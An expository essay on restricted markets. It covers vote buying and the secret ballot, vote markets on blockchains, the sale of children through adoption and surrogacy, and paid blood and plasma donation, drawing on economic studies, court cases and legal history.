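### Why fewer people voted

Turnout fell in many American states after they adopted the secret ballot. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, estimated that the secret ballot lowered turnout in elections for governor by 7 percentage points, after controlling for other election laws. He concluded that many people had voted for the money and stopped voting once the parties stopped paying.

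*Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* (2015) attributes the fall in turnout to the layout of the new ballots instead. Some states listed each party's candidates in a single column. Others grouped candidates by office, so voters had to look for their party's candidate again for each post. The study covers elections for governor from 1870 to 1910 and finds a significant fall in turnout in the states that grouped candidates by office. Both layouts hid the vote equally well, so secrecy can't explain the difference in turnout.

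A ballot that was harder to fill in would have put off people who read poorly. In Brazil, spoiled and invalid votes increased after it adopted the Australian ballot in 1955, presumably because illiterate people couldn't fill it in. This makes Aidt and Jensen's result on education harder to interpret. Turnout may have fallen most in states with the least schooling because people there had been selling their votes, or because they had trouble reading the ballot.

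Parties could also lower turnout deliberately. Cox and Kousser (1981), in *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, compared New York's turnout from 1870 to 1916 with newspaper stories about its elections. They found that after the state introduced the secret ballot in 1890, newspapers reported parties paying their opponents' supporters to stay home. A fall in turnout is therefore weak evidence that corruption declined.

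### Ways around secrecy

The secret ballot hides whom people vote for, but not whether they went to the polls. A party can therefore pay its own supporters to vote or the other side's supporters to stay away, and check that they did. The only obstacle is the law. *New York Statutes § 17-142 Giving consideration for franchise*, for example, prohibits both kinds of payment. Researchers who count the two together can miss their effects, because one raises turnout and the other lowers it.

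Federal law also forbids paying people to register to vote. In October 2024 a political committee funded by Elon Musk began giving away $1 million a day to people who had signed its petition supporting free speech and gun rights. Only registered voters in swing states were eligible. The committee said it was not paying anyone to register, but critics said the eligibility rule in effect did so. A Pennsylvania judge let the giveaway continue after the committee's lawyers said it chose the winners as paid spokespeople and not at random.

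Musk went further in Wisconsin in March 2025, announcing that he would hand out two $1 million checks, in appreciation for voting, at an event open only to people who had voted in a state supreme court election. He soon dropped the voting requirement and said the checks would go to spokespeople for another petition. Courts declined to stop him, and the candidate he supported lost.

Voting by mail removes the privacy of the voting booth. A buyer can watch someone fill in a ballot at the kitchen table, or fill it in himself. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes a Chicago precinct in the early 1980s where people sold their votes for two dollars, a glass of wine or a cigarette. The precinct captain also told officials to cast absentee ballots for every resident of a care home, so he didn't have to pay the residents anything.

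Voters can also photograph their ballots. Italy banned camera phones from voting booths in 2008. New Hampshire banned sharing ballot photos in 2014, but a federal appeals court struck down the law two years later on free speech grounds, noting that the state had no evidence of anyone using such photos to buy votes. A photograph is imperfect proof of how someone voted, because a voter may be able to take one, spoil that ballot and ask for another.

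In some democracies, the law requires a secret ballot but votes are not reliably secret in practice. Argentina adopted secret voting in 1912, but its parties were still printing their own ballots in 2003, when 37 percent of voters in a survey said that party workers could find out how someone had voted. These workers often live in the neighborhoods they canvass and are good at guessing how people voted. Teorell and colleagues also cite field experiments in Africa, which found that vote buying raised turnout and won votes even under a nominally secret ballot.

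Vote buying can also survive in places with an Australian ballot. Ohio had used one for about twenty years when Judge A. Z. Blair investigated vote selling in Adams County in 1910 and 1911. He later described the case in his article "Seventeen Hundred Rural Vote-Sellers," which Ironic Sans lists in *The Voter Fraud That Time Forgot*.

### Votes on a blockchain

Some online organizations have recreated open voting. Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, let people who hold a digital token vote on how to manage software or money, usually with one vote per token. A public ledger called a blockchain records how each account voted, which lets a seller prove to anyone that they voted as promised. A program can hold the buyer's money and release it automatically when the vote appears, so neither side has to trust the other.

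People have built open markets for votes that buyers can check. Voters on Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, decide which of its trading pools receive newly issued tokens. Groups that want the tokens pay for votes through a service called Votium, and participants openly call the payments bribes. This fits the theory that people will pay for votes when they can check what they bought, though the comparison with elections is loose because DAOs, the online organizations that hold such votes, often have no rule against selling them.

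These votes can do serious harm to people who had no part in the deal. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for the length of a single transaction and used it to gain a two-thirds majority in Beanstalk, a digital currency project. The attacker approved a proposal to hand over the project's funds, then repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million.

### Should people be free to sell their votes?

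The philosopher Christopher Freiman argued for legal vote markets in a 2014 article, *Vote Markets*. He reasoned that buyers and sellers both expect to benefit from a sale, or they wouldn't agree to it. A market would also let people who care a great deal about an election gain influence from people who hardly care, which they can't do when everyone has one vote. He also argued that citizens are already allowed to vote for selfish reasons, such as a candidate's promise to cut their taxes.

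Jason Brennan, who co-wrote *Markets without Limits*, made a narrower claim in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011). He thinks people should vote only for what they have good reason to believe serves the common good, and otherwise stay home. He sees nothing wrong with taking money to cast a vote that meets this standard. This moral defense of individual sales does little to support a legal market, because no official could reliably tell which votes met the standard.

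The price formula in Aidt and Jensen's model poses a problem for Freiman's point about people who care more. Suppose two voters would lose equally from a bad policy, but one is poor, so an extra dollar matters four times as much to her. She will sell her vote for a quarter of the other's price, so a buyer will go to her first, even though she cares just as much about the result.

The stronger objection is that a sold vote harms people outside the deal. Suppose a town of 101 voters is deciding on a contract that would earn a builder $2,000 and cost each voter $100. The builder offers $10 for a vote. A voter who sees a one-in-fifty chance that her ballot will decide the result expects to lose only $2 by selling, so she accepts. If 51 people do the same, the builder gets his contract for $510. Each seller ends up $90 worse off, and the other 50 voters lose $100 each without agreeing to the sale.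 After the bribes are counted, the town loses $9,590 and the builder gains $1,490.

Voters could in theory outbid a vote buyer, since together they have far more to lose, but each would rather let the neighbors pay. Ignorant and selfish votes also harm other people and nobody bans them, as a defender of vote markets can point out, but those voters don't all vote as one buyer tells them. Promising a tax cut also differs from buying votes, because people get the tax cut whichever way they voted and the other candidates can argue against it.

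The builder may not even need the $510. In *Bribing Voters* (2007), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed that a buyer can sometimes control a vote for almost nothing. The builder could promise each person $101 if she votes yes and her vote is decisive, and one cent if she votes yes and it isn't. Each person then does slightly better by voting yes, whatever the others do. If all 101 people vote yes, no single vote is decisive, and he owes $1.01 in total. But the offer works only if he can see how each person voted.

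## Children: adoption without sale, and the dispute over surrogacy

Courts are the main enforcers of the ban on selling children. The ban can't work like the secret ballot, which keeps vote buyers from knowing whether they got what they paid for, because people who buy a baby know whether they received one. In the United States an adoption becomes final only when a judge approves it, and the judge can look into who paid whom. Adopters may still pay agencies and lawyers tens of thousands of dollars, as long as nobody pays the mother for her child.

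### From baby farms to priceless children

In the late nineteenth century, nobody was buying unwanted babies. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer traces how that changed in *From Baby Farms to Baby M*, which builds on her 1985 book *Pricing the Priceless Child*. In the 1870s, a mother who could not keep her baby paid a "baby farmer" about $10 to take it. Families who took in other people's children mostly wanted older ones who could work. Then child labor laws and compulsory schooling cut children's earnings, and parents came to value them for emotional reasons instead. Couples began looking for infants to love, and by the 1930s some paid $1,000 or more for one. Zelizer attributes these high prices to the growing belief that a child's worth could not be measured in money.

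The University of Oregon's *Baby Farming*, by the historian Ellen Herman, says that most baby farming amounted to what people now call family day care. But many infants died on the farms from disease and poor sanitation, and some baby farmers collected money twice, from the mother and then from the adopters. In Chicago in the 1910s a child cost up to $100, paid partly up front and the rest in installments. Newspaper exposés helped persuade most states to act against the business by about 1920, through measures such as licensing and the inspection of foster homes.

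These laws governed who could place a child, but 34 of the 48 states still had no law about the sale of babies in 1955, according to History News Network's *The Shameful Practice of Buying and Selling Babies Doesn't Only Happen Overseas*. That year Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on what his subcommittee called "the adoption racket." Witnesses described prices from $1,500 to $5,000 or more, when the median family earned $4,800 a year. Doctors, lawyers, maternity homes and sometimes judges took a share. Buyers wanted healthy white infants and returned babies they considered defective or found to be of mixed race. Kefauver's bill to outlaw the trade failed, and so did an amended version in 1965.

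The states instead passed laws that let adopters cover a birth mother's medical bills, and often some living costs, but made it illegal to pay for her consent. By 1995 every state barred the sale of parental rights, according to an article for the Cato Institute by Donald Boudreaux, an economist who wanted to legalize such sales. The ban spread while demand was strong. The Forward reports that in the 1950s ten couples competed for every baby a mother gave up for adoption.

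### Would a higher price end the shortage?

Landes and Posner (1978), in *The Economics of the Baby Shortage*, argued that the limit on payments to birth mothers caused the shortage of babies for adoption. Elisabeth Landes was an economist, and Richard Posner is the judge whose economic account of rape Radin criticized. A woman with an unplanned pregnancy could raise the child, have an abortion or choose adoption, but the law let her receive little more than her expenses for adoption, rarely above $3,000. Landes and Posner argued that a larger payment would persuade more women to choose adoption. Since nobody could lawfully offer one, couples who would have paid more waited three to seven years, gave up, or turned to the black market, where babies reportedly cost $9,000 to $40,000.

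Landes and Posner argued that the limit on paying parents caused the shortage of babies for adoption. They rejected the explanation that abortion and single motherhood had caused it by reducing the number of babies, since even a scarce good, such as truffles, is available to anyone who pays the going price. They thought the limit also left more children in foster care, because parents had no financial reason to give up their rights early, and by the time they did, the child might be too old for most adopters.

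They roughly estimated the unmet demand. Among white American women over 50 who had ever married, 10.8 percent had no children, but only 4.4 percent of young white wives expected to have none. They multiplied the difference by about two million white marriages a year and got roughly 130,000 couples who might want to adopt, compared with some 37,000 white babies and children adopted by nonrelatives. The two percentages come from different generations, and some of the young wives may have changed their minds about having children.

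The argument also depends on how many women would respond to money. Suppose that at the legal payment of $3,000, 400 women a year in some state place a baby and 1,000 couples want one. If each extra $1,000 persuades 50 more women and makes 50 couples drop out, supply meets demand at $9,000, with 700 adoptions. If each extra $1,000 persuades only 10 more women, supply meets demand at $13,000, with 500 adoptions. The queue disappears in both cases, but in the second it does so mainly because 500 couples have dropped out.

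Landes and Posner had no data on this response, so they proposed a trial in which agencies would charge richer adopters more and use the surplus to pay pregnant women who were considering abortion. The trial was much more modest than the open market many readers thought they were proposing. Adler and Alvarez (2020), in *Property Rights in Children*, recall that critics widely denounced the article's ideas as inhumane.

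### The child is not a party to the deal

Landes and Posner themselves acknowledged the most serious objection. Economists presume that a voluntary trade benefits the people who make it, here the birth parents and the adopters, but that presumption does not extend to the child.

Landes and Posner replied that agencies might not do better. An agency screened out unfit couples and then served the rest in order of arrival, and it knew little about a newborn beyond its need for love, food and shelter. Children adopted independently, with much less screening, matched other children of similar backgrounds in IQ and school achievement at age 11 but did worse on some psychological tests. Landes and Posner also expected people to take good care of a child who had cost them a lot, and they would have required a basic background check.

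The follow-up study is weak support for a market because, as they conceded, many of the children probably did not go to the highest bidder. It suggests that some agency screening was unnecessary, but it can't show what would happen if a mother's income depended on which couple she chose.

Other critics compared the proposal to slavery. Landes and Posner answered that buyers would get only the rights and duties of ordinary parents, and that their proposal covered newborns, not older children. Boudreaux likewise wrote of a market in parental rights. A buyer of parental rights would not own the child, but would still get the child because he or she had paid.

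Another objection is that prices would rank children. Landes and Posner agreed that published prices would show white babies costing more than others, and that this might worsen racial tension. They considered this largely a symbolic problem, because differences in supply and demand already produced different prices. Later evidence from legal adoptions supports their description, but also gives critics reason to worry.

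### Fees that behave like prices

Baccara, Collard-Wexler and colleagues (2010), in *Gender and Racial Biases*, followed about 800 cases that an American adoption facilitator posted online between 2004 and 2009. Adopting a Black child was expected to cost $8,000 less than adopting a white or Hispanic child, and adopting a girl $2,000 more than adopting a boy. Agency fees often made up more than 80 percent of the total. Differences in the cost of living might explain part of the racial gap, since mothers' expenses vary from place to place, but they can hardly explain the gap between girls and boys.

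Adopters' racial preferences were stronger than the differences in fees suggest. When a baby's sex was unknown, a given applicant showed interest about 13 percent of the time if the baby was not Black and 1.7 percent of the time if it was. Baccara and colleagues calculated that adopting a Black baby would have to cost at least $38,000 less to make up for this difference. The actual gap in fees was smaller, so prices in an open market might well differ more by race than agency fees do.

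Some adoption agencies have openly set fees by race. Beth Hall, the director of a California organization that helps place minority infants, told the Illinois Times that about a quarter of the agencies calling her had explicit policies to do so. She estimated that up to half of all agencies and adoption lawyers based fees on race.

The courts watch the mother's side of the transaction more closely. Baccara and colleagues explain that before finalizing an adoption, a judge receives a social worker's report on the new home and checks that payments to the mother covered only permitted expenses. The mother cannot give up her rights until after the birth. If she changes her mind in time, she keeps the child and the adopters generally can't recover what they spent. Her position is similar to that of a bribed voter in a voting booth, who can take the money and still vote as he likes.

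*Price and Pretense in the Baby Market* (Krawiec, 2012) describes a legal trade in which adopters' payments range from nothing to over $100,000. Krawiec argues that the ban mostly limits what birth mothers receive while agencies, lawyers and other intermediaries profit. Landes and Posner had similarly blamed adoption agencies for opposing a market that would compete with them. Agencies do have a financial reason to defend the ban, and the people who might gain from a market are scattered. Many are couples who will stop caring about the issue once they have a child, and others are not yet born. But self-interest doesn't explain why so many people with no stake in adoption found the proposed market appalling.

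### The decline of adoption between countries

Payments are harder to police when the adopters and the mother live in different countries, especially if a fee that seems ordinary to the adopters is several years' income where the child was born. The Hague Conference on Private International Law's *Final Act* (1993) contains an adoption convention meant to address this. Authorities in the child's country must ensure that payment did not induce anyone's consent and that the mother consented only after the birth. They must also first consider placing the child within that country. Accredited agencies must be nonprofit. Participants may charge costs and reasonable professional fees, but nobody may derive "improper financial or other gain."

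The convention does not set a figure for a reasonable fee. A later document from the Hague Conference on Private International Law has sections on competition to find children, dependence on adoption money and "a market around adoption." In Guatemala's adoption market, private lawyers arranged more than 4,000 adoptions a year by Americans at the peak, at up to about $30,000 each. Some intermediaries paid or deceived mothers or stole children. The government stopped accepting new cases at the end of 2007.

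International adoptions worldwide fell from more than 45,000 in 2004 to fewer than 5,000 a year in the early 2020s. Americans adopted almost 23,000 children from abroad in 2004 and 1,275 in 2023. Adoptions fell mainly because the countries that had sent children stopped or cut back. Russia barred American adopters in 2013 during a political dispute. China, which had sent more than 160,000 children abroad since 1992, ended international adoption in September 2024, except for stepchildren and the children of close relatives.

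South Korea was still the largest source of children for American adopters in 1990, although by then it had a developed economy. *The Baby Trade* attributes this partly to stigma against children of unmarried or ethnically mixed parents. In March 2025 the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that the government had violated adoptees' rights by failing to supervise private agencies. Agencies had falsified records to make children with living parents look like orphans, and had sometimes substituted one child for another. The commission recognized 56 of the 367 complainants as victims. The president apologized that October, and in December the government said it would end foreign adoptions by 2029.

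Rules against selling children account for only part of this decline. China and South Korea had grown richer and had far fewer births, so they had fewer children to place. But the scandals persuaded some governments that they could not keep money from corrupting foreign adoption, so they ended it altogether. The Netherlands, a receiving country, stopped accepting new applications in 2024. Ending foreign adoption also makes it harder for children to find homes. Foreigners used to adopt American babies too, and Baccara and colleagues estimated from their data that excluding foreigners would reduce a baby's chance of finding adopters by a third.

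### Baby M

The biggest disagreement about what counts as selling a baby is over surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for someone else to raise. The legal scholar Martha Field writes in *Surrogate Motherhood* that surrogates had borne about 500 babies for a fee by 1986. In most of these early cases the surrogate was also the genetic mother, because she had conceived with the client's sperm.

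Mary Beth Whitehead agreed to do this for William Stern and his wife in New Jersey for $10,000. After the birth in 1986, she decided to keep the girl, known in court as Baby M, and fled to Florida. The Sterns found her there and recovered the baby. Brenner and Resnick (1987), writing in a socialist magazine, saw the case as the market entering one of the last sacred parts of life.

The trial judge enforced the contract, but in 1988 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that it violated the state's ban on paying for an adoption. The Sterns said they were paying for Whitehead's services, but the court pointed out that she would get nothing if she miscarried before the fifth month and only $1,000 if the baby was stillborn. "There are, in a civilized society, some things that money cannot buy," it wrote. The court still gave Stern custody, based on the child's best interests, and allowed Whitehead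 visits.

Five years later the California Supreme Court reached the opposite result on another $10,000 contract. Anna Johnson had carried an embryo made from the egg and sperm of a married couple, Crispina and Mark Calvert. The court held that Crispina was the legal mother, because she had intended to bring about the birth and raise the child. On this view Johnson had no parental rights to sell, and the money was payment for pregnancy and labor. Gestational surrogacy, in which the woman who carries the child is not its genetic mother, is now medically routine and has become the usual form of surrogacy in the United States.

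### Why the same principle leads to opposite laws

New York banned paid surrogacy in 1992, after the Baby M case, but has allowed it for gestational surrogacy since February 2021. Its law requires the intended parents to pay for the surrogate's own lawyer and her health insurance. It also forbids making compensation depend on the child's traits, which addresses the worry that some children would be priced above others. Michigan made paid surrogacy contracts a crime in 1988 and began allowing them in April 2025. New Jersey, where the Baby M case arose, has recognized gestational agreements since 2018.

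Italy has moved the other way. It banned surrogacy at home in 2004, and in October 2024 it made using a surrogate abroad a crime for Italians, punishable by up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €1 million. In 2025 Reem Alsalem, the United Nations special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, called for a worldwide ban on surrogacy in every form. She wanted governments to punish clients and intermediaries but not surrogates.

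Supporters of both kinds of law say they oppose selling children. They disagree partly about who a child's legal parents are at birth. If the woman who gives birth is always the legal mother, as in Italian law, a paid surrogate has handed over her own child for money. If the intended parents have been the legal parents all along, as in New York, she has nothing to transfer and has only sold her work. In 2018, a UN expert on the sale of children thought that paid surrogacy as then practiced usually amounted to selling a child. She thought it need not if the surrogate was the legal parent at birth, had no duty to hand the child over and was paid only for the pregnancy.

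Under New York's rule, parentage follows from the agreement, so whether the clients are buying someone else's child depends largely on how the law defines a parent. A legislature could not make baby selling harmless by declaring that the buyers had been the parents since conception. The genetic link in the California case makes the clients' claim to be the parents already more convincing, but New York also allows clients to use donated eggs and sperm. The timing of payment better indicates what they are buying. Monthly payments that continue through a failed pregnancy look like wages for the surrogate, while a large sum due only on delivery of a living child looks like a price for the child.

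Some opponents object to selling the pregnancy as well. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that it degrades women's labor and treats children as commodities. Others worry that poor women will accept risks they would otherwise refuse. Neither objection clearly applies to unpaid surrogacy, and Krawiec notes that people would praise a woman who carried a child for her infertile sister. Italy and Alsalem would ban all surrogacy, including unpaid arrangements like this one. Such bans don't necessarily reflect public opinion. Roth and the economist Stephanie Wang found majority support for legal surrogacy in Germany and Spain, which prohibit it.

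Bans on paid surrogacy are also hard to enforce once the baby is born. Britain lets surrogates receive reasonable expenses and does not enforce surrogacy contracts, but a judge may approve a larger payment afterward. Judges almost always do, including for contracts made abroad, because refusing could leave the child without a legal tie to the people raising it.

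## Blood and plasma: a norm of free giving that depends on paid imports

American law forbids selling kidneys but allows selling blood. A blood bank may pay donors if it labels the bag "paid donor", yet almost all the blood that American hospitals transfuse comes from unpaid donors. Companies do pay Americans for plasma, the liquid part of blood, and turn it into medicines, many of which go to patients in countries that discourage paying donors.

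### Titmuss's case against paying for blood

Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, made the best-known case for unpaid blood donation in his 1970 book *The Gift Relationship*. He argued that blood from paid donors is more dangerous, that payment drives out free giving, and that a market in blood weakens the bonds between strangers. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

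The main danger was hepatitis. Titmuss (1971) explained in *The Gift of Blood*, an essay taken from the book, that no laboratory test could detect the virus, so doctors had to trust donors to tell the truth about their health. A donor who badly needs the money has a reason to lie. Titmuss cited a study of 68 heart surgery patients at the National Institutes of Health, in which 53 percent of those who received almost entirely commercial blood caught hepatitis, compared with none of those who received almost entirely volunteer blood.

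Titmuss estimated that Americans sold about half of the eight million units of blood and plasma collected each year in the mid-1960s. Only 7 percent came from people who gave freely to strangers. In New York City, the paid share of donations rose from 14 percent in 1952 to 55 percent in 1966. He thought commercial blood banks were growing partly at the expense of voluntary programs. But his figures can't show whether payment discouraged volunteers or hospitals bought blood because too few people volunteered. Later economists took him to mean that payment could reduce the total supply, though some scholars deny that he predicted this.

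Titmuss's fears about solidarity are clearest in his account of a dispute in Kansas City. A married couple opened a commercial blood bank in a slum there in 1955. The husband had been a banjo teacher and a used-car salesman, and a witness described "worms all over the floor." Local hospitals came to rely on a nonprofit blood bank instead. In 1966 the Federal Trade Commission ruled, by three votes to two, that the hospitals and the nonprofit had illegally conspired to restrain trade. An appeals court set the ruling aside in 1969, but Titmuss saw the ruling as a sign of what would follow if the law treated blood as merchandise, and he warned that hearts and kidneys might be next. Congress instead banned organ sales in 1984, while plasma companies continued to pay donors.

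### What testing did to the safety argument

In the mid-1970s, auditors from the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that the hepatitis tests then available caught only 15 to 40 percent of the blood that could transmit the disease. At 21 blood banks, they found 4.9 positive tests per thousand units of paid blood and 1.7 per thousand units of volunteer blood.

Poverty predicted infection better than payment did. In GAO's analysis, the poverty rate where donors lived accounted for 63 percent of the variation between donor groups, and whether they were paid accounted for 36 percent. The two overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. One blood bank's paid donors were hospital employees whom it had tested repeatedly, and they had fewer than half as many positive tests as its volunteers. It stopped paying donors anyway, to comply with a new national policy. Payment was a rough proxy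 for risk, but it was useful when the tests missed most infected blood.

Better tests made a donor's payment status a much less useful proxy for safety. In *Quality and safety for substances of human origins* (2024), Elias, Lacetera and colleagues argue that plasma medicines are now safe whether or not the donors were paid. Manufacturers normally don't use a person's first donation unless a second one also passes the tests, and they treat plasma to destroy or remove viruses. Elias, Lacetera and their three co-authors, who include Alvin Roth, favor compensating donors, but decades of experience with American plasma products support their claim about safety.

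HIV contaminated plasma in the early 1980s, before a test for it existed. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995) describes how manufacturers mixed plasma from at least 1,000 donors, and sometimes 20,000 or more, in a single batch, so a few infected donors could endanger many patients. Companies had also been collecting plasma in prisons, and they closed nearly all of those sites between December 1982 and January 1984. About half of all Americans with hemophilia, who depended on clotting medicines made from plasma, became infected. The best remaining argument against paying donors is that tests can't find an unknown virus, and the next one may also be most common among people who need cash. But France did not pay its donors, and its clotting products still infected more than a thousand people with hemophilia.

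### Why American blood became free and plasma didn't

Illinois was one of the first states to act against paid blood. From October 1972, every bag had to carry a label showing whether the donor was paid or a volunteer. From July 1973, doctors using paid blood also had to record the reason in the patient's chart. Before the law, more than half of the blood transfused in Chicago came from paid donors. One Chicago blood bank distributed 4,893 units of paid blood in the first half of 1973 and 2,770 in the second.

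Chicago made up part of the difference with blood from elsewhere. According to GAO, the city's four major blood banks received 20,000 more units from other states in 1973 than they sent out, about 15 percent of their supply. One of the banks was shipping blood from paid donors out of Illinois in exchange for blood from volunteers.

In July 1973 the federal government announced a National Blood Policy that called for an all-volunteer system. The three organizations whose members collected about 80 percent of the country's blood planned to stop paying donors by the end of 1975. Time magazine reported that Cedars of Lebanon Hospital in Los Angeles, which used to buy 40 percent of its blood, was switching to volunteers. In 1978 the Food and Drug Administration required blood labels nationwide to state whether the donor was paid or a volunteer.

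The labeling rule does not ban payment, but *A Penny for Your Clots?* (2020), a law article, concludes that American regulation rules out direct payment for transfusion blood in practice. This is probably because hospitals don't want to explain to a patient or a jury why they used blood marked "paid donor" when they could have used blood marked "volunteer donor." The rule discourages hospitals by disclosing what they are getting, unlike the secret ballot, which discouraged vote buyers by hiding whether they got the votes they paid for.

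Blood banks can still give donors rewards that don't count as payment. The FDA's *Blood Donor Classification Statement, Paid or Volunteer Donor* (2019) treats cash of any amount as payment, along with anything a donor can easily turn into cash. A television set generally counts, but T-shirts and raffle tickets don't, however valuable the raffle prize. A gift card doesn't count if it carries the donor's name and nobody else can use it or redeem it for cash.

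The rule does not cover plasma that companies collect to make medicines. The Institute of Medicine explains that the government allowed commercial plasma collection because volunteers could not meet the demand. Giving plasma takes longer than giving blood, because a machine separates out the plasma and returns the blood cells to the donor. Donors in the United States can give plasma up to twice a week, compared with once every eight weeks for whole blood. Elias and colleagues estimate that one person with hemophilia needs clotting medicine from about 1,200 donations a year. By the early 1990s, American centers were collecting plasma about 13 million times a year and paying donors $15 to $20 each time.

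### Does payment drive donors away?

Crowding out happens when an offer of payment makes people less willing to give freely. Titmuss's claim about blood went without a real experimental test for more than thirty years. Then Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, asked 262 Swedish students who were not already donors to take the health examination that new donors need. They randomly assigned the students to be offered nothing, 50 kronor (about $7), or a choice between keeping the 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity.

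Without payment, 43 percent of the students agreed. With payment, 33 percent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But among women, payment cut the share who agreed from 52 to 30 percent, and the charity option brought it back to 53. About a third of the men agreed in every group. Mellström and Johannesson suggest that people give blood partly to look generous, and that taking money makes them look less so. This would explain why the charity option worked, even though anyone in the paid group could have given the money away afterward.

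The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Each group had only about 50 women, so the fall among them amounts to about eleven people, and the experiment was not designed to compare women with men. It also measured who agreed to an examination rather than who gave blood, although most people examined and approved on those days donated within a year.

Larger field trials found the opposite. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reviewed studies of actual blood donation in the United States, Argentina, Switzerland and Italy in *Science* in 2013. Macis reports that 18 of the 19 rewards studied increased donations, and that more valuable rewards had larger effects. The exception was a free cholesterol test, which had been among the most popular rewards in surveys. Where researchers could check, they found no rise in unsuitable donors or unusable blood.

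The studies differ in what they can show:

| Study | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Over 10,000 previous donors, some offered a lottery ticket or a cholesterol test | Lottery tickets raised donations, with no drop afterward |
| United States | Nearly 100,000 people, some offered rewards of different values | Donations rose with the value of the reward |
| Argentina | Information, social recognition and economic rewards | Only the more valuable economic rewards worked |
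| Italy | Donations by workers who could get a paid day off | A 40 percent rise in annual donations |

*Blood Donations and Incentives*, by Goette and Stutzer, found that the rewards in the Swiss trial had the strongest effect on less motivated donors. This is encouraging for blood services, but everyone in the trial had given blood before, so it didn't test how rewards affect newcomers. The Argentine trial, reported by Iajya, Lacetera and colleagues in *The Effects of Information, Social and Economic Incentives*, is useful because it took place in a middle-income country with a blood shortage. The Italian figure, from the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Economic incentives increase blood donations with no safety effects, says UTM research*, is the largest, but the researchers observed an existing benefit and did not assign it at random.

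Part of the American increase came from donors who switched blood drives. In the trial of nearly 100,000 people, Lacetera, Macis and Slonim found in *Rewarding Altruism* that donors moved to the drives that offered rewards, and that donations fell briefly after the offer ended. The same researchers also studied nearly 14,000 Red Cross drives. Their abstract, quoted by the political scientist Chris Blattman in *Markets in bloody everything*, attributes a substantial part of the increase to donors who left neighboring drives without rewards. A blood service that counted only its rewarded drives would therefore overestimate the gain.

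The American experiment also found one sign of crowding out. According to Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011), donors who got a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to give again. They may have felt that the card diminished what they had done.

The Swedish and later results are compatible because the studies tested different offers. Mellström and Johannesson offered cash to newcomers, while the field trials mostly offered gifts. Macis notes that researchers did not describe these gifts as payment and typically gave them to anyone who showed up, even people who could not donate. The trials are good evidence that a blood service can use small rewards without losing donors. They provide much less evidence about openly buying blood, and a trial lasting a few months could not show whether a market slowly weakens solidarity across a society.

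### Europe's rule and its imports

EU Regulation 2024/1938 covers blood, plasma, tissues, sperm and other substances from the human body, but not solid organs. It forbids collectors from offering donors financial inducements. Governments may allow compensation, including a fixed allowance, but they must cap it at a level meant to ensure "financial neutrality," which leaves donors neither richer nor poorer. Advertising for donors may not mention the compensation. According to the European Parliament's *Standards of quality and safety for substances of human origin*, the rules apply from August 2027.

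How much this changes will depend on how each country calculates a donor's losses. Elias and colleagues collected figures on how much of the plasma each country needs for immunoglobulin, an antibody medicine, comes from its own donors. The figures date from 2017 to 2020, and this is a selection:

| Country | Share of need met at home | What donors get |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 100% | €30–40 |
| Germany | 100% | €25 |
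| Hungary | 100% | €30 |
| Italy | 76% | Paid leave from work |
| France | 50% | No reward listed |
| Netherlands | 45% | No reward listed |
| Spain | 34% | No reward listed |

The five countries in the full comparison that paid donors all met their own plasma needs, and none of the nine others did. Payment may not be the only reason. Germany, Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic also let private companies collect plasma, and companies open more collection centers where they expect to find donors.

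Copenhagen Economics' *The Impact of Plasma-Derived Therapies in Europe* (2026) estimates that Europe imports around 40 percent of the plasma it needs for medicines and relies on the United States. It also recommends more compensation for European donors and finds no clear evidence that paying for plasma reduces unpaid blood donation. These conclusions need independent support, because the report was commissioned by Takeda, a drug company that sells plasma medicines and would benefit from a larger plasma supply. Elias and colleagues separately estimate that the United States supplies about 70 percent of the world's plasma, and that all the countries that allow payment together supply nearly 90 percent.

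The regulation does not stop these imports. It does not require its own import permits for plasma used to make medicines, because other EU laws already license the importers. Europe has also long depended on these imports. By the early 1990s, American companies were selling about $645 million worth of plasma products a year there.

### Canada's bans and their exceptions

Canada's blood system infected roughly 2,000 people with HIV in the 1980s, and many thousands more with hepatitis C. In 1997 a public inquiry led by Justice Horace Krever recommended against paying blood or plasma donors except in rare circumstances. Quebec's civil code already barred people from selling parts or products of their bodies. Ontario outlawed payment in 2014, after a company prepared to open paid plasma clinics there. Alberta followed in 2017 and British Columbia in 2018.

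At the time, Canada imported more than four-fifths of the plasma products it used for immunoglobulin treatment, mostly from paid American donors. The bans therefore did little to keep paid plasma from Canadian patients. Alberta repealed its ban in 2020, and companies could already pay donors in provinces such as Saskatchewan.

Ontario has kept its ban on paying for plasma, but the law exempts Canadian Blood Services, the nonprofit that runs the blood supply outside Quebec. In 2022 Canadian Blood Services made an agreement with Grifols, a Spanish company, to collect plasma in Canada and turn it into immunoglobulin for Canadian patients. Canadian Blood Services does not pay its own donors, but Grifols does, and by 2025 it was paying donors in Ontario. Canadian Blood Services says the exemption covers Grifols as its agent, but opponents dispute this.

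### Hypocrisy or a workable division?

Critics can fairly call this arrangement hypocritical. If paid plasma is too dangerous to collect in Paris, it should also be too dangerous to give to patients there. If payment violates a donor's dignity, it does so in Texas too, and European demand encourages the practice. European governments keep their principle while Americans, many of them poor, sell the plasma. Elias and colleagues add that European imports help push up the world price, so patients in poorer countries may get less medicine.

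Defenders can reply that blood and plasma differ enough to justify different rules. Hospitals can get enough blood for transfusion from local volunteers, and a government may reasonably want to protect that system from competition from paid collection. Nobody has shown that volunteers alone could supply enough plasma. A country may also ban its own residents from selling plasma and still import medicine made from plasma sold legally abroad. On this view, imports let Europe keep a valuable custom without leaving people with hemophilia or immune disorders untreated.

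This defense is convincing for unpaid blood, but it is inconsistent with two of the usual reasons for not paying for plasma. A government that accepts imported paid plasma can't consistently say the plasma is unsafe or that buying it is always wrong. It can still say it wants to protect its own poorer residents from pressure to sell, although it then leaves poor Americans to face that pressure.

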